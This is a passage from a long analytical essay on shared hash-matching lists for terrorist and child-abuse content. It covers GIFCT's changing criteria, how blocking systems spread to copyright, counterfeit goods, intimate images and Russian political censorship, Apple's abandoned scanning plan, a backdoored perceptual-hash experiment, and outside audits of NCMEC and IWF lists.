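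Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network wanted a scale from partisan through fringe and violent extremist to terrorist. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, proposed categories for "inspirational", "ideological" and "instructional" material. The "inspirational" category would have raised the question of what to do with racist memes, music and novels.

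GIFCT included none of these schemes in its three additions. It also did not compile its own list of terrorist groups and individuals, which was one of Byman and Meserole's two main recommendations. They argued that government lists would always be politically biased, and that having no independent list was a greater risk than the legal and reputational risks of making one. The companies, however, told GIFCT that some governments put journalists, activists and opposition parties on terrorist lists, and they feared pressure from undemocratic countries to adopt such lists. GIFCT left the question open in 2021, and in 2023 reported that it kept no list.

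In the same review, Erin Saltman and Tom Thorley of GIFCT's staff warned that if the database's criteria covered dangerous instructions in general, members might end up hashing bomb-making guides that people use for hunting, military training or fireworks. They called this "scope creep", which is very close to Koops's term, and recommended that new categories be easy to define and specific to terrorism and violent extremism.

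The additions have hardly changed the list's size. Four years later, it contained about 200 distinct texts among some 408,000 items. That count may slightly understate the change, because GIFCT also planned to hash images from the PDFs, which would count as images rather than texts. GIFCT's breakdown has no line for web addresses, although its current description of the database still lists them as a type of content. Its 2025 account of the taxonomy mentions manifestos and branded publications but not web addresses.

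### From a closed list to flexible criteria

A less obvious change probably matters more. In 2021 all four of the database's behavioural labels began with "UN List", so a hash marked as glorification of terrorism had to come from a UN-designated group. Such groups accounted for 93% of all hashes, and the other 7% came from attacks covered by GIFCT's special procedure.

The UN list used to settle whether a group's material qualified, but by the end of 2023 it had become one consideration among several. GIFCT reported that it followed no particular government's list and took the UN's approach "into account" when judging whether an entity was terrorist or violent extremist. In its 2025 report, GIFCT says material can enter the database under the behavioural labels as well as through a link to the UN list, and calls this a "more flexible, behavior-based framework".

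The flexible criteria fit Koops's definition of function creep better than the widely discussed addition of manifestos does. They brought in no new kind of file, and a hash that a company adds under them carries the same "glorification" label as one from 2018. GIFCT did not conceal the change, since it published revised criteria in December 2022. It also had a respectable reason, because a rule that covers al-Qaeda's propaganda but not a neo-Nazi group's is hard to defend. But outsiders can no longer look up which groups are covered.

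Outsiders also cannot measure how many hashes the new criteria have added. GIFCT breaks down the 2025 total by behaviour and by attack, but does not report the share from UN-listed groups, which was 93% in 2021. Members can also label hashes by ideology, such as Islamist extremism, white supremacy or Hindutva, a form of Hindu nationalism, but only 7% of hashes had such a label at the end of 2023. That is too few to show whether the bias the human rights consultants identified has shrunk.

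The United States has meanwhile applied the word "terrorist" more broadly. In February 2025 it designated eight drug cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. In September President Trump declared antifa, a loose movement of left-wing activists, a domestic terrorist organisation, and in November the State Department designated four European groups that it linked to antifa. These designations would not have mattered under GIFCT's original rule, because none of the groups was on the UN list. Under the flexible criteria, a company that decided to treat a cartel as a terrorist entity could plausibly submit one of the cartel's execution videos.

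GIFCT's account of how the taxonomy has evolved mentions neither set of designations. This is weak evidence about government pressure, because a company could add such material without any change to the taxonomy. The number of requests governments make to GIFCT is not much better evidence. GIFCT reported one request in 2020, from British law enforcement, which it referred to the member companies, and no formal requests for data or access in 2023. A government can also influence the list indirectly, as Europol can, by referring a video to the company that hosts it.

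GIFCT has also gained more control over additions to the list. GIFCT (2022) reported that its staff had finished taking over management of the database from member companies, and by 2025 GIFCT could create hashes itself.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

At the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, an average of about six each. An item can have several hashes because the database accepts several types, and altered copies of a picture can each have their own. The rise of about 123,500 hashes that GIFCT reported in a year may therefore represent fewer than 123,500 new pieces of propaganda.

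The number of distinct items is a better measure of growth, and it rose slowly, from 390,000 at the end of 2023 to 408,000 two years later. Distinct images increased from about 290,000 to 329,000, while videos fell from about 96,000 to 79,000. Unless GIFCT changed how it counts, members withdrew more videos than they added.

Comparing the content categories is harder because GIFCT has changed the denominator. Its label for glorification covers "content that glorifies, praises, condones or celebrates attacks after the fact". In April 2021 Douek, in *The Most Important Database You've Never Heard Of*, raised concerns that the definition was unclear and that the label covered 72% of the database. The 2025 figure of 75.62% is not directly comparable, because it is a share only of hashes with a behavioural label, which are about 92% of the total. The 72% was a share of everything in the database,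 including footage from particular attacks.

The table below shows each glorification figure as a share of the total for all four behavioural labels, so that the figures can be compared. The earliest figure comes from GIFCT's 2019 *Transparency Report*.

| Date | Distinct items | Glorification, as GIFCT reported it | Glorification, as a share of items with a behavioural label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 200,000 | 85.5% | about 86% |
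| July 2020 | about 300,000 | 72% | about 79% |
| July 2021 | about 320,000 | 77.2% | about 83% |
| End of 2023 | about 390,000 | 62% | about 72% |
| End of 2025 | about 408,000 | 75.62% | about 76% |

On this basis the share has fallen since 2020, though not steadily. Even this comparison is rough, because the earlier percentages may be based on distinct items and the later ones on hashes, and a much-copied video can have many hashes. The safest conclusion is that glorification has always been by far the largest category.

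Glorification is the category that depends most on judgement. A threat to bomb a named building is fairly easy to recognise, but whether a video condones an attack or merely reports it can depend on a few words of commentary. Just Security, a US website on national security law, quotes a Twitter employee who said that aggressive enforcement against the Islamic State can also flag innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters, and that society in general accepts that inconvenience to others.

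At the end of 2025, about 13% of all hashes had a label for one of the 13 attacks. Behavioural labels and attack labels overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These figures count hashes, not posts, so they do not show how many uploads matched an entry, how many matching uploads companies removed, or how many removals were mistakes.

GIFCT publishes one indicator of quality, which is members' feedback on whether they agree with an entry. By the end of 2025 about 2% of hashes had feedback, and the vast majority of it was favourable. In 2023 fewer than one in 10,000 of the hashes with feedback drew an objection that the content did not belong in the database. The entries may be very accurate, but companies may simply be more likely to respond when they agree. For the other 98%, the only recorded opinion is that of the company that added the hash.

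### More members, and one fewer

GIFCT grew from four members in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025. A record seven members joined in 2025: Anthropic (the AI company that makes the Claude models), SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. X, a founding member when it was called Twitter, left that year. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal trust and safety work.

These numbers overstate the list's reach. GIFCT counted Meta as a new member in 2023, although Facebook had been a member since the start. Members also get other benefits, such as research and briefings, and need not use the database. GIFCT names 23 services that use it or are connecting to it, and none of the seven newcomers is among them. Most of the newcomers could still connect, which would extend the list's reach. Because the list is voluntary, it can also lose reach. X has left, for example, and someone whose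 video is blocked by members may still be able to post it there.

### Does a match lead to removal?

In response to worries about the list's growth, GIFCT says that adding a hash does not prompt "any direct or automatic action" on another member's service. A match is supposed to prompt a human review. If it always did, a wrong or doubtful entry would take up some of a reviewer's time and do little other harm.

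JustPaste.it, a Polish site for posting text and images, is a good test of this claim. It was one of the sites IS supporters had linked to from Twitter, and one of the first small services to connect to the database. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* discusses a case study that GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism published about the site. JustPaste.it had one employee. Facebook provided a developer and a handbook, and the connection took about a month.

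The case study's account of the rules supports GIFCT's claim. Companies that find a match do not have to report it and are "not even required to take action". CEP found this disturbing and concluded that governments should legislate, because a voluntary system could not guarantee that content would be removed.

But a company that is free to ignore a match is also free to remove it without looking, and could set its software to delete every match. The case study recommended the database partly because it let the site "consult verified terrorist content" and rely less on reports from users and governments. A one-person company that regards the entries as already verified has little reason to check them again. E-International Relations, a website for scholars of world politics, also describes the site as limited by its lack of staff.

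JustPaste.it would have had difficulty reviewing matches independently anyway. In 2021 its written terms prohibited only material that was "unlawful for you to possess", including terrorist content. To apply its own rules to a video labelled as glorification, the employee would have had to decide whether the video was illegal, possibly without understanding the language. This doesn't prove that the site removed matches automatically, but it does show why GIFCT's assurance is weakest for the small companies that need the list most.

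### From voluntary to compulsory

The law has also changed since 2017, when European leaders were threatening to legislate. The EU adopted a regulation on terrorist content in 2021, and it has applied since June 2022. An authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove an item, normally within one hour. Companies that persistently fail to comply risk fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. If an authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, the service must take further measures against it.

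The regulation does not make hash lists compulsory. Services choose their own measures, and authorities cannot oblige them to monitor everything users post or to use automated tools. It also defines terrorist content more narrowly than GIFCT's label does. Glorifying an attack counts as incitement only if the material advocates terrorist offences and so creates a danger that somebody will commit one. Material published for journalism, research, education or art is exempt. Even so, the one-hour deadline gives a small European service such as JustPaste.it a strong reason to use a shared list, because it will never receive an overnight removal order for an item it blocked at upload.

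The United Kingdom has come closer to requiring hash matching itself. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023. In December 2024 it published its first codes of practice, which call for certain services to check uploads against hashes of child sexual abuse material. In June 2025 it proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and to intimate images shared without consent, with final decisions scheduled for 2026. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act. Services can use other measures, but they must be able to show that these meet the same duty, so following the code would usually be safer for a small company.

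Ofcom's proposal would extend hash matching from child-abuse images to terrorist content, as the technology companies did in 2016, but with legal force. Services that adopted the measure would need hashes to match against, and GIFCT's database is an obvious source for those that qualify for membership. GIFCT could still truthfully say that its list triggers no automatic action, but a company that ignored a match would have to consider how to justify that to the regulator.

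## Did the same machinery spread to copyright, intimate images and political speech?

Ofcom's June 2025 proposal covered intimate images shared without consent as well as terrorist content. People who worry about function creep often say that hash matching has also spread to copyright filters, political censorship and phone scanning. Some of these examples are stronger than others. A convincing one must share an origin with the child-abuse lists, because similar systems can develop independently. It must also involve a change that somebody carried out, because a police agency can request an extension that nobody makes.

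### Copyright fingerprinting came first

YouTube's Content ID, which recognises copyrighted video and audio, cannot have grown out of PhotoDNA, because it is older. Google announced a test version, called YouTube Video Identification, on 16 October 2007 (Needle, 2007, *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?*). Earlier that year, it had licensed audio-fingerprinting software from Audible Magic. Microsoft and Farid produced PhotoDNA in 2009.

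Copyright owners pressed YouTube to build Content ID. Viacom, a media company, was suing YouTube for more than $1 billion when a YouTube product manager said the new tool went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities". Copyright owners gave YouTube copies of their works and chose what would happen when the software found a match. According to YouTube's *Improving Content ID* (2012), more than 3,000 owners had supplied over 500,000 hours of reference material within five years.

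The borrowing that is documented ran from copyright to counter-terrorism, when YouTube and Facebook used copyright software to block Islamic State videos in 2016.

Like the terrorism list, YouTube's Content ID is prone to context errors, such as flagging a clip that a film critic shows in a review. In 2012 YouTube added an appeals process for disputed claims, but clarified the next day that the copyright owner, not YouTube, would review potentially invalid claims. The party that benefits from a match was therefore also the first to judge it. The system now handles more than 2.5 billion claims a year.

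### Cleanfeed and the Newzbin2 judgment

Copyright owners did take over a system built for child protection, but it was one for blocking websites. The IWF keeps a list of web addresses where child-abuse images appear, separate from its list of hashes. It updates the address list twice a day and sends it encrypted to internet providers, which block the addresses. In 2004 BT, then the largest British provider, launched a system called Cleanfeed to do this.

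Arnold (2014), in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*, a later judgment on website blocking, described how Cleanfeed worked. When a customer requests a page, BT's equipment first checks the server's numerical address. If that server hosts anything on the list, a second stage checks the full web address and blocks the request if it matches an entry. All other requests go through, so BT can block one page without blocking innocent sites on the same server. Like PhotoDNA, the method works on any entry, whatever its subject.

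Film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2 with Cleanfeed, the system BT used for child-abuse sites. The original Newzbin was a paid service that helped users find pirated films on Usenet, an old system of message boards. It shut down after the High Court found it liable for copyright infringement in 2010, but the near-identical Newzbin2 soon opened under new owners outside the court's reach. *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) explains that the studios then turned to section 97A, a provision that ministers had added to British copyright law in 2003 and that nobody had yet used successfully. It lets the High Court issue an order against a service provider that has "actual knowledge" of someone using its service to infringe copyright.

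Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011. BT said it could not have actual knowledge of infringement without knowing which customer had copied which film. Arnold held that it was enough for BT to know that Newzbin2's users infringed copyright on a large scale and that some of them were BT customers. BT also said the order would amount to general monitoring of its customers, which European law forbids governments to require. Arnold replied that blocking one named site was a specific and limited duty. He also considered that the restriction on freedom of expression had a basis in law, because anyone reading section 97A could have foreseen such an order.

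BT then asked Arnold not to use the power. It argued that film and television made up only about 70% of Newzbin2's content, that users could get round a block, and that a flood of similar requests would follow. Silicon UK reported that BT called the order the "thin end of the wedge". Arnold thought the fear of a flood was unfounded. The studios had needed two expensive court cases to get this far, so he expected copyright owners to save their money for the "more egregious infringers".

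None of the arguments Meale records depended on Cleanfeed's original purpose. The court asked what BT knew and whether the order was proportionate, and proportionality was easier to establish because the system already existed. BT had estimated that it could start blocking a site for £5,000 and add each new address for £100. Designing and installing a blocking system from nothing would have cost far more, and a judge might have weighed an order to do so differently.

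Arnold was right that the targets would mostly be notorious sites such as The Pirate Bay, but BT was right about the numbers. Arnold's 2014 judgment lists the orders that followed, which covered 41 websites by October of that year, with applications for another 36 waiting. The providers had stopped opposing the applications, so judges decided most of them on paper without a hearing. An unopposed order cost film studios about £14,000 per site, plus about £3,600 a year for monitoring, a modest price for a large studio. ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access to Internet Piracy* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of sites, or thousands including their substitute addresses.

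The orders also led to unrelated sites being blocked by mistake. In August 2013 BT and Virgin blocked a server address that the Premier League had wrongly submitted for blocking, and for four days their customers could not reach several unrelated sites, including that of the Radio Times, a television listings magazine. In December Sky blocked the image-sharing service Imgur while trying to block a film piracy site.

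Some providers kept copyright blocking separate from their child-protection systems. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a new system, TalkTalk used equipment it had bought for parental controls, and EE also kept the two apart. BT and Virgin used the same system for both, though BT later added another. The courts made orders against all five. Keeping the equipment separate protected the child-protection system from interference, but it did not limit what a court could order a provider to block. The IWF's list continued to cover only child sexual abuse.

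### From pirated films to weight-loss drugs

The orders soon spread beyond copyright. In the 2014 case, the owner of the Cartier and Montblanc brands asked the five main providers to block sites selling counterfeit watches, jewellery and pens. Parliament had passed no equivalent of section 97A for trade marks, so Arnold relied on the High Court's general power to grant an injunction whenever it is "just and convenient". He recognised that success would probably bring more applications. 11 South Square's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* records that he included a sunset clause, so the orders would expire unless somebody renewed them.

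The Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that courts could make site-blocking orders on ordinary principles of fairness. Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, later applied to block four sites selling counterfeit and unlicensed medicines. Mellor (2026), in *Novo Nordisk A/S & Anor v British Telecommunications & Ors*, accepted the company's submission that "any form of civil or criminal wrongdoing will suffice" to give the court the power to make an order. The power began with one section of copyright law and no longer depends on the kind of wrong, though the court must still decide that an order is necessary and proportionate.

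A month later the company had found over 130 more sites. To avoid returning to court for each one, it asked for the right to decide for itself which sites qualified and to tell the providers to block them. Johnson (2026) was at first sceptical because, under some combinations of the criteria, a private company would be enforcing medicines law even where nobody had infringed its own trade marks, and the sites could not see the criteria. He still approved the scheme because the medicines could seriously harm buyers, the regulator had struggled to close the sites and supported the plan, and publishing the criteria would help sellers evade them. The order kept its sunset clause, and anyone who runs a blocked site can apply to have the block lifted and, on conditions, to see the criteria.

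The criteria are kept secret for the same reason that hash lists are. The scheme also resembles the early terrorism database, because one company adds an entry and other companies act on it. It differs in that a judge has approved written criteria and a named opponent can challenge the result.

Each of these steps appeared in a published judgment with reasons, which makes them easier to contest than a new entry on a hash list. But no legislature voted on whether internet providers should block websites for any kind of wrongdoing. Parliament had created a more specific power to block copyright-infringing sites in 2010, but after a critical report by Ofcom the government announced on 3 August 2011 that it would not use it. Someone who followed only the legislation would have concluded that Britain had abandoned website blocking for copyright, when the Newzbin2 judgment had opened the way to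 it six days earlier.

### Intimate images

Few people object to extending hash matching to intimate images posted without consent. StopNCII, a free service run by the charity behind Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, opened in December 2021 with Meta's support. An adult who fears that a former partner will post a private photograph selects it on their own phone or computer. The device computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies look for matches and decide under their own rules whether to remove them.

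NCMEC started a similar service, Take It Down, in February 2023 for sexual images taken when the person was under 18. It does not ask for the person's name. These services are clearly connected to the child-abuse lists. NCMEC runs Take It Down, and StopNCII hashes photographs with PDQ, which GIFCT also uses.

An analyst looks at a picture before adding its hash to a child-abuse list, while nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures behind its hashes. This spares victims from showing them to a stranger, but it also means that someone could submit the hash of a newspaper photograph without StopNCII noticing. The safeguard is that the company with the matching upload looks at it, so a small company that removes matches automatically would have no protection against a false entry.

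The analogy with child-abuse images is stronger for intimate images than for terrorist propaganda, because publication itself harms the person in the picture. The person who asks for the block is also the one who knows best whether they consented. Errors of context can still happen, because an image that a performer chose to publish has the same hash as a stolen copy, but such errors should be less common than with videos of armed groups.

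By Koops's definition, this looks more like open innovation than function creep. The organisers announced the new purpose and built separate lists for it, so users of the child-abuse lists did not find other material added to them. So extending a technique to new material is not by itself evidence that something went wrong.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, shares its name with NCMEC's service but did not create it. The Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. They had until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty.

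The law does not require platforms to join a shared list, but hashing is the obvious way to find identical copies, so the law moves the practice from voluntary towards compulsory, much as Ofcom's codes do in Britain. Supporters point out that victims had often waited weeks for an answer while an image spread. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accept that the harm is serious but object to the removal procedure. A platform faces a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the law protects it if it removes too much in good faith. The law also sets no specific penalty for false requests. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online. His remark illustrates why a removal duty with a short deadline needs a way to deal with bad requests, though it is not evidence that he has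 made any.

### Shared lists for influence operations and deepfakes

People most fear these systems being extended to political speech, and there was plenty of pressure for that in the United States after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Douek collected the proposals made up to early 2020. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bipartisan report cited NCMEC as a model for cooperation between companies and government against foreign influence campaigns. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wanted a consortium like the ones banks use to share data about fraud, so that someone removed from Facebook could not just open an account on Twitter. Researchers at New York University cited both PhotoDNA and GIFCT as models. A Stanford report proposed a permanent coordinating body and an exemption from competition law so that companies could work together.

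There were sound practical reasons for these proposals. Investigators found that one suspected Russian operation in 2019 had used more than 30 platforms and nine languages, and smaller services could take months to find accounts that a larger one had already removed. But the companies were already sharing information in private. In September 2019, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter met US law enforcement agencies to discuss the next election, and few details emerged. The Stanford researchers argued that closer coordination needed outside oversight to be legitimate.

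Danielle Citron, a law professor, coined the term "censorship creep" for the use of a tool on new kinds of speech. Douek later called the broader development "content cartel creep", arguing that cooperation between companies also spreads, which leaves users with fewer places to post something that one company has rejected.

The permanent body did not appear, though companies kept meeting officials before the 2020 election and said so publicly. In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary agreement in Munich to cooperate against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. No shared hash list of political influence material comparable to GIFCT's is publicly known. Companies may share hashes privately, and Scheffler and Mayer include misinformation among the material that hash matching has been "used or proposed" to detect.

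One reason may be that hashes are poorly suited to finding influence operations. A post is usually part of an influence operation because of who is behind it. If a Russian agency posts a patriotic picture about gun rights and a real voter reposts it, both copies have the same hash. To find these operations, companies need to compare accounts, payments and patterns of posting. The politics also became more difficult, as Republican-led states sued the federal government over its contacts with social media companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's order limiting those contacts, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had the right to seek it.

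Douek reports that people wanted a database like GIFCT's for deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or videos), both to stop fake videos from swinging elections and to protect people from fake sexual images. Companies now have a shared list for the sexual fakes, because StopNCII accepts synthetic intimate images, but they have none for political ones. This is probably in large part because sexual fakes are easier to define. A person can say that they did not consent to a sexual image of themselves, but a fake video of a politician may be satire, education or fraud, and nobody has a simple rule for telling these apart.

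### Russia's child-protection blocklist

The Russian government did use a blocking system justified by child protection against its political opponents. A law passed in July 2012 created a national register of banned websites, which opened that November. The law's stated purpose was to protect children from harmful information. Officials could list pages without a court order if they contained child pornography, information about drugs or descriptions of suicide methods, and internet providers then had to block them.

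Parliament passed another law in December 2013, which took effect the following February. It allowed the prosecutor general to have sites blocked without a court order if they called for riots, "extremist" activity or participation in unauthorised protests. On 13 March 2014, as Russia was annexing Crimea, providers received orders to block three opposition news sites, Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and Ezhednevny Zhurnal, as well as the blog of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

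The orders had a different legal basis from the child-protection entries, so officials did not simply add opposition sites to the same list. But both relied on the same regulator, Roskomnadzor, and on the providers' duty to block what it told them to. By March 2014 the providers had been carrying out such instructions for 16 months.

The first system had already blocked innocent sites. In December 2012 a news site about electronic publishing became unavailable because it shared a server address with a collection of cannabis-themed folk tales that the drug control agency had listed. Its owner, Vladimir Kharitonov, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in June 2020 that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and ruled the same way in the cases brought by the three opposition news sites.

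The Russian case is limited evidence about Britain or the United States because the regimes differ. British copyright owners had to persuade a judge, internet providers could oppose them in court, as BT did over Newzbin2, and orders now include expiry dates and a right for blocked sites to apply for changes. Russian prosecutors needed no judge, and the domestic courts did not protect the sites afterwards. A government determined to silence its critics would probably have blocked them even without a child-protection register. But the register gave it trained staff, cooperative providers and a public justification that few people were willing to oppose. The Russian case is therefore better evidence of the harm done by extending a blocking system than of whether a democracy would extend one.

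### Scanning on the user's device

Apple tried to prevent this kind of extension through design. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs against hashes of known child-abuse images before uploading them to Apple's iCloud storage. The phone would attach an encrypted record of the comparison to each picture. The phone's owner would not be able to read these records, and Apple would be able to open them only if an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at the pictures and, if they were abuse images, report the account to NCMEC.

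Apple also tried to limit what could go on the list. A hash would qualify only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it, so one government could not add a political image through an organisation it controlled. Apple also promised to refuse any government's request to add material other than child-abuse images. Critics answered that a country could pass a law requiring Apple to break that promise. Two governments could also agree on what to add.

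Researchers at Princeton who had developed a similar system came to share these worries. According to Scheffler and Mayer, who was one of those researchers, both the researchers and eventually Apple were more reluctant about such designs than their supporters were. Apple postponed its plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a campaign group that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, which was much the same argument its critics had made. Apple never switched the system on, so nobody extended it. The episode shows that widespread objections can stop a system before it starts, at least when no law prevents the company from withdrawing it.

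In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to detect child sexual abuse material. Two months later, Europol officials suggested at a meeting with the Commission that detection would also help with other areas of crime, according to minutes that Balkan Insight, a news site, reported on in September 2023. They reportedly also wanted the planned EU centre to pass on all the data it received, because even an innocent image might later prove useful to the police. The Commission's side reportedly told them to be realistic, given how sensitive the proposal already was.

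The Commission's proposal remained limited to child sexual abuse, so the request did not extend it. But officials made the request only two months after the Commission published the proposal, and it is some of the most direct evidence available that an agency with an interest in wider scanning saw a child-protection system as a place to start.

### A face hidden inside a hash

Apple designed its safeguards on the assumption that controlling a system's list would control what it searched for. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether someone could get round such controls by altering the algorithm instead.

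PhotoDNA follows steps that its designers wrote by hand. Newer perceptual hashes, including the one Apple planned to use, come from neural networks. Developers train a network on many images until it gives similar hashes to an original and its altered copies. They do not write the rules it uses and cannot easily work them out from the finished network.

Jain and colleagues trained such a network both to recognise copies of an image, its ordinary task, and to give similar hashes to different photographs of one particular person's face. An ordinary perceptual hash should treat a new photograph of the same person as an unrelated picture. In the altered network, either a copy of a photograph or a new photograph of that person could produce a match.

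The researchers found that they could activate the second function by adding to the list a single image that looks illegal. The image's hash has to be close to the hashes the network gives photographs of the target, because the software matches by distance. Phones running the software would then flag pictures of that person as copies of the listed image.

This would be hard to detect. The network does not recognise faces in general, so an inspector who tested it on photographs of other people would not find the hidden function. An analyst who opened the new entry would see an image that appeared to belong on the list. Even Apple's rule about organisations in two countries might not help, because both organisations could accept the image in good faith.

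The experiment was a laboratory demonstration, and there is no evidence that anybody has put such a function into a deployed system. The attacker would have to supply the algorithm and get an image onto the list, which is far more than an ordinary hacker could do. A government that required companies to use its own software might manage both. With an ordinary hash list, the hidden danger is that somebody adds an unsuitable picture, which an honest audit would find. With a neural network, an auditor would also need to know who trained it and on what data, and might still miss the function.

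### How the cases compare

| Case | Shared ancestor with the child-abuse lists | Pressure to extend | Extension that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright fingerprinting (Content ID) | No. It began in 2007, before PhotoDNA | Lawsuits by copyright owners | None from child protection. Copyright technology later helped to block terrorist videos |
| UK website blocking | Yes. BT built Cleanfeed for the IWF's list of web addresses | Film studios, then record companies, brand owners and a drug maker | Yes, from 2011 for copyright, and later for trade marks and medicines. The IWF's list did not change |
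| Intimate images | Yes. The services use the same technique, and NCMEC runs one of them | Victims, campaigners and legislators | Yes, openly and on separate lists, from 2021. US law has required removal of known identical copies since 2026 |
| Influence operations | Only as a model that supporters cited | US senators, a congressman and university researchers | No shared hash list is publicly known |
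| Deepfakes | Yes for sexual images, through StopNCII | Fears about elections and sexual privacy | Yes for sexual images, but not for political ones |
| Russia's website register | Partly. The 2012 law was about protecting children, but did not use the hash lists | The government itself | Yes. Officials used the same regulator and providers against opposition sites from 2014, under a new law |
| Apple's scanning plan | Yes. It would have used hashes of child-abuse images | Critics expected demands from governments | None. Apple dropped the plan in 2022 |
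| EU scanning proposal | Yes. It concerns child sexual abuse material | Europol, by Balkan Insight's account | None. The Commission's proposal remained limited to child sexual abuse |
| Face recognition in a hash | Yes. It uses the same kind of matching | None. Researchers were testing a risk | None outside the experiment by Jain and colleagues |

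## Who checks the lists from outside, and what have they found?

On at least one occasion, at NCMEC in 2023, outsiders opened the file behind every entry on a hash list. The IWF invites a small team every few years to look at part of its work. Consultants and researchers have studied GIFCT's rules and organisation, but apparently none has published a count of entries checked.

| | NCMEC | IWF | GIFCT |
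|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the original files | NCMEC's analysts and, for eight weeks, nine auditors | IWF staff and, under supervision, visiting inspectors | The company that added the entry, until it deletes the file |
| Who adds and removes entries | NCMEC, after three reviews | IWF analysts and assessors | Member companies and GIFCT's staff |
| Outside checks | An audit in 2023 | Inspections led by a retired judge, including in 2019 and 2022 | Reviews of governance and criteria |
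| Entries examined | 538,922 files, twice each | "A considerable number" in 2019, no figure in 2022 | No published figure |
| Result | 59 exceptions | Reasonable and consistent decisions | Recommendations |

### The audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC invited bids in April 2023 and chose Concentrix, which moderates content for large corporations. Concentrix (2024) described the work in a letter to NCMEC. Nine moderators passed fingerprint checks, then worked at NCMEC's secure office in Rochester, New York, from 16 October to 8 December 2023. NCMEC trained them to use its software but gave them no direction once they had started. The list held 325,885 videos and 213,037 images. Moderators reviewed every file twice, separately, and decided whether they agreed with NCMEC that it met the US federal definition of child pornography.

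They agreed about all but 59 of the files, or roughly one in 9,100. Fifty files did not meet the definition and five were cartoons or anime. Two videos were damaged and would not play. The moderators could not tell whether the other two files showed a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

Each of the nine moderators had to complete about 120,000 reviews, or 3,000 a day if all of them worked eight-hour days for the full eight weeks. They spent only 40% to 65% of their working time looking at files, so a review took about four to six seconds on average. Most of the files were videos. That is probably enough time to recognise the abuse of a small child, but it is not enough to think hard about whether somebody is 17 or 18.

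The moderators also knew what NCMEC had decided, because their task was to agree or disagree with it. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), Concentrix did the $300,000 job for free, and NCMEC hoped the result would encourage more companies to use the list. None of this suggests that the moderators hid mistakes. An audit with paid, sceptical reviewers would probably have reached a similar figure for the obvious cases, but it might have found more exceptions among the files showing teenagers.

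An audit of this kind checks a list against the rule in force at the time. The earliest PhotoDNA list excluded older children, but the federal definition covers anyone under 18, so a sexual picture of a 16-year-old would not have qualified for that list but would pass the audit. Auditors can therefore confirm that every entry follows the rule even as the rule widens.

### Inspections of the IWF

The IWF's inspections take their present form partly because of Lord Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, who audited its compliance with human rights law in 2014. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Human Rights Audit* summarises his findings and the board's replies. He concluded that restricting child-abuse images was consistent with human rights law, and that the IWF, although a private body, carried out public acts that courts could review. He also recommended that the IWF, whose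 remit then included criminally obscene adult content, deal only with child sexual abuse material.

The board postponed a decision on the remit, but by November 2019 the IWF had given up responsibility for adult content. The inspectors who recorded the change did not explain it, so Macdonald's advice may have been only one reason. Still, it is a rare example of an organisation narrowing its remit after an outside review recommended it.

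Macdonald also wanted a senior lawyer to lead the inspections, and the IWF appointed Sir Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge. *Independent Inspection Report 2019* (Hedley, Humphreys and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-day visit by a judge, a professor of cyber security, a former police officer and a psychologist. The inspectors sat with analysts, looked at a "considerable number of images" and were satisfied that the analysts' judgements were reasonable and consistent. A similar team spent two days at the IWF in November 2022 and came to much the same view, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Inspection Report 2022* (2022).

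Neither team reported how many images it had seen or how it had chosen them. By the end of 2024 the list contained 2,883,015 hashes, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025), so any two-day visit could cover only a tiny part of it. But if inspectors checked *n* random entries and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate for the whole list was below about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for a sample of 1,000. Nobody can make this calculation without knowing how the inspectors picked the images.

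The 2022 inspectors reported that the IWF's own quality team, which checks the work of its analysts and assessors, intervened in 8% to 10% of cases, mostly over technical points. This is not the error rate of the finished list, because the team exists to catch mistakes, but it does show that even specialists who look at this material every day need their work checked. In 2019, Hedley and colleagues worried about "cosiness" between the quality staff and the analysts, who shared a room. The quality team now reports to a different director, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*.

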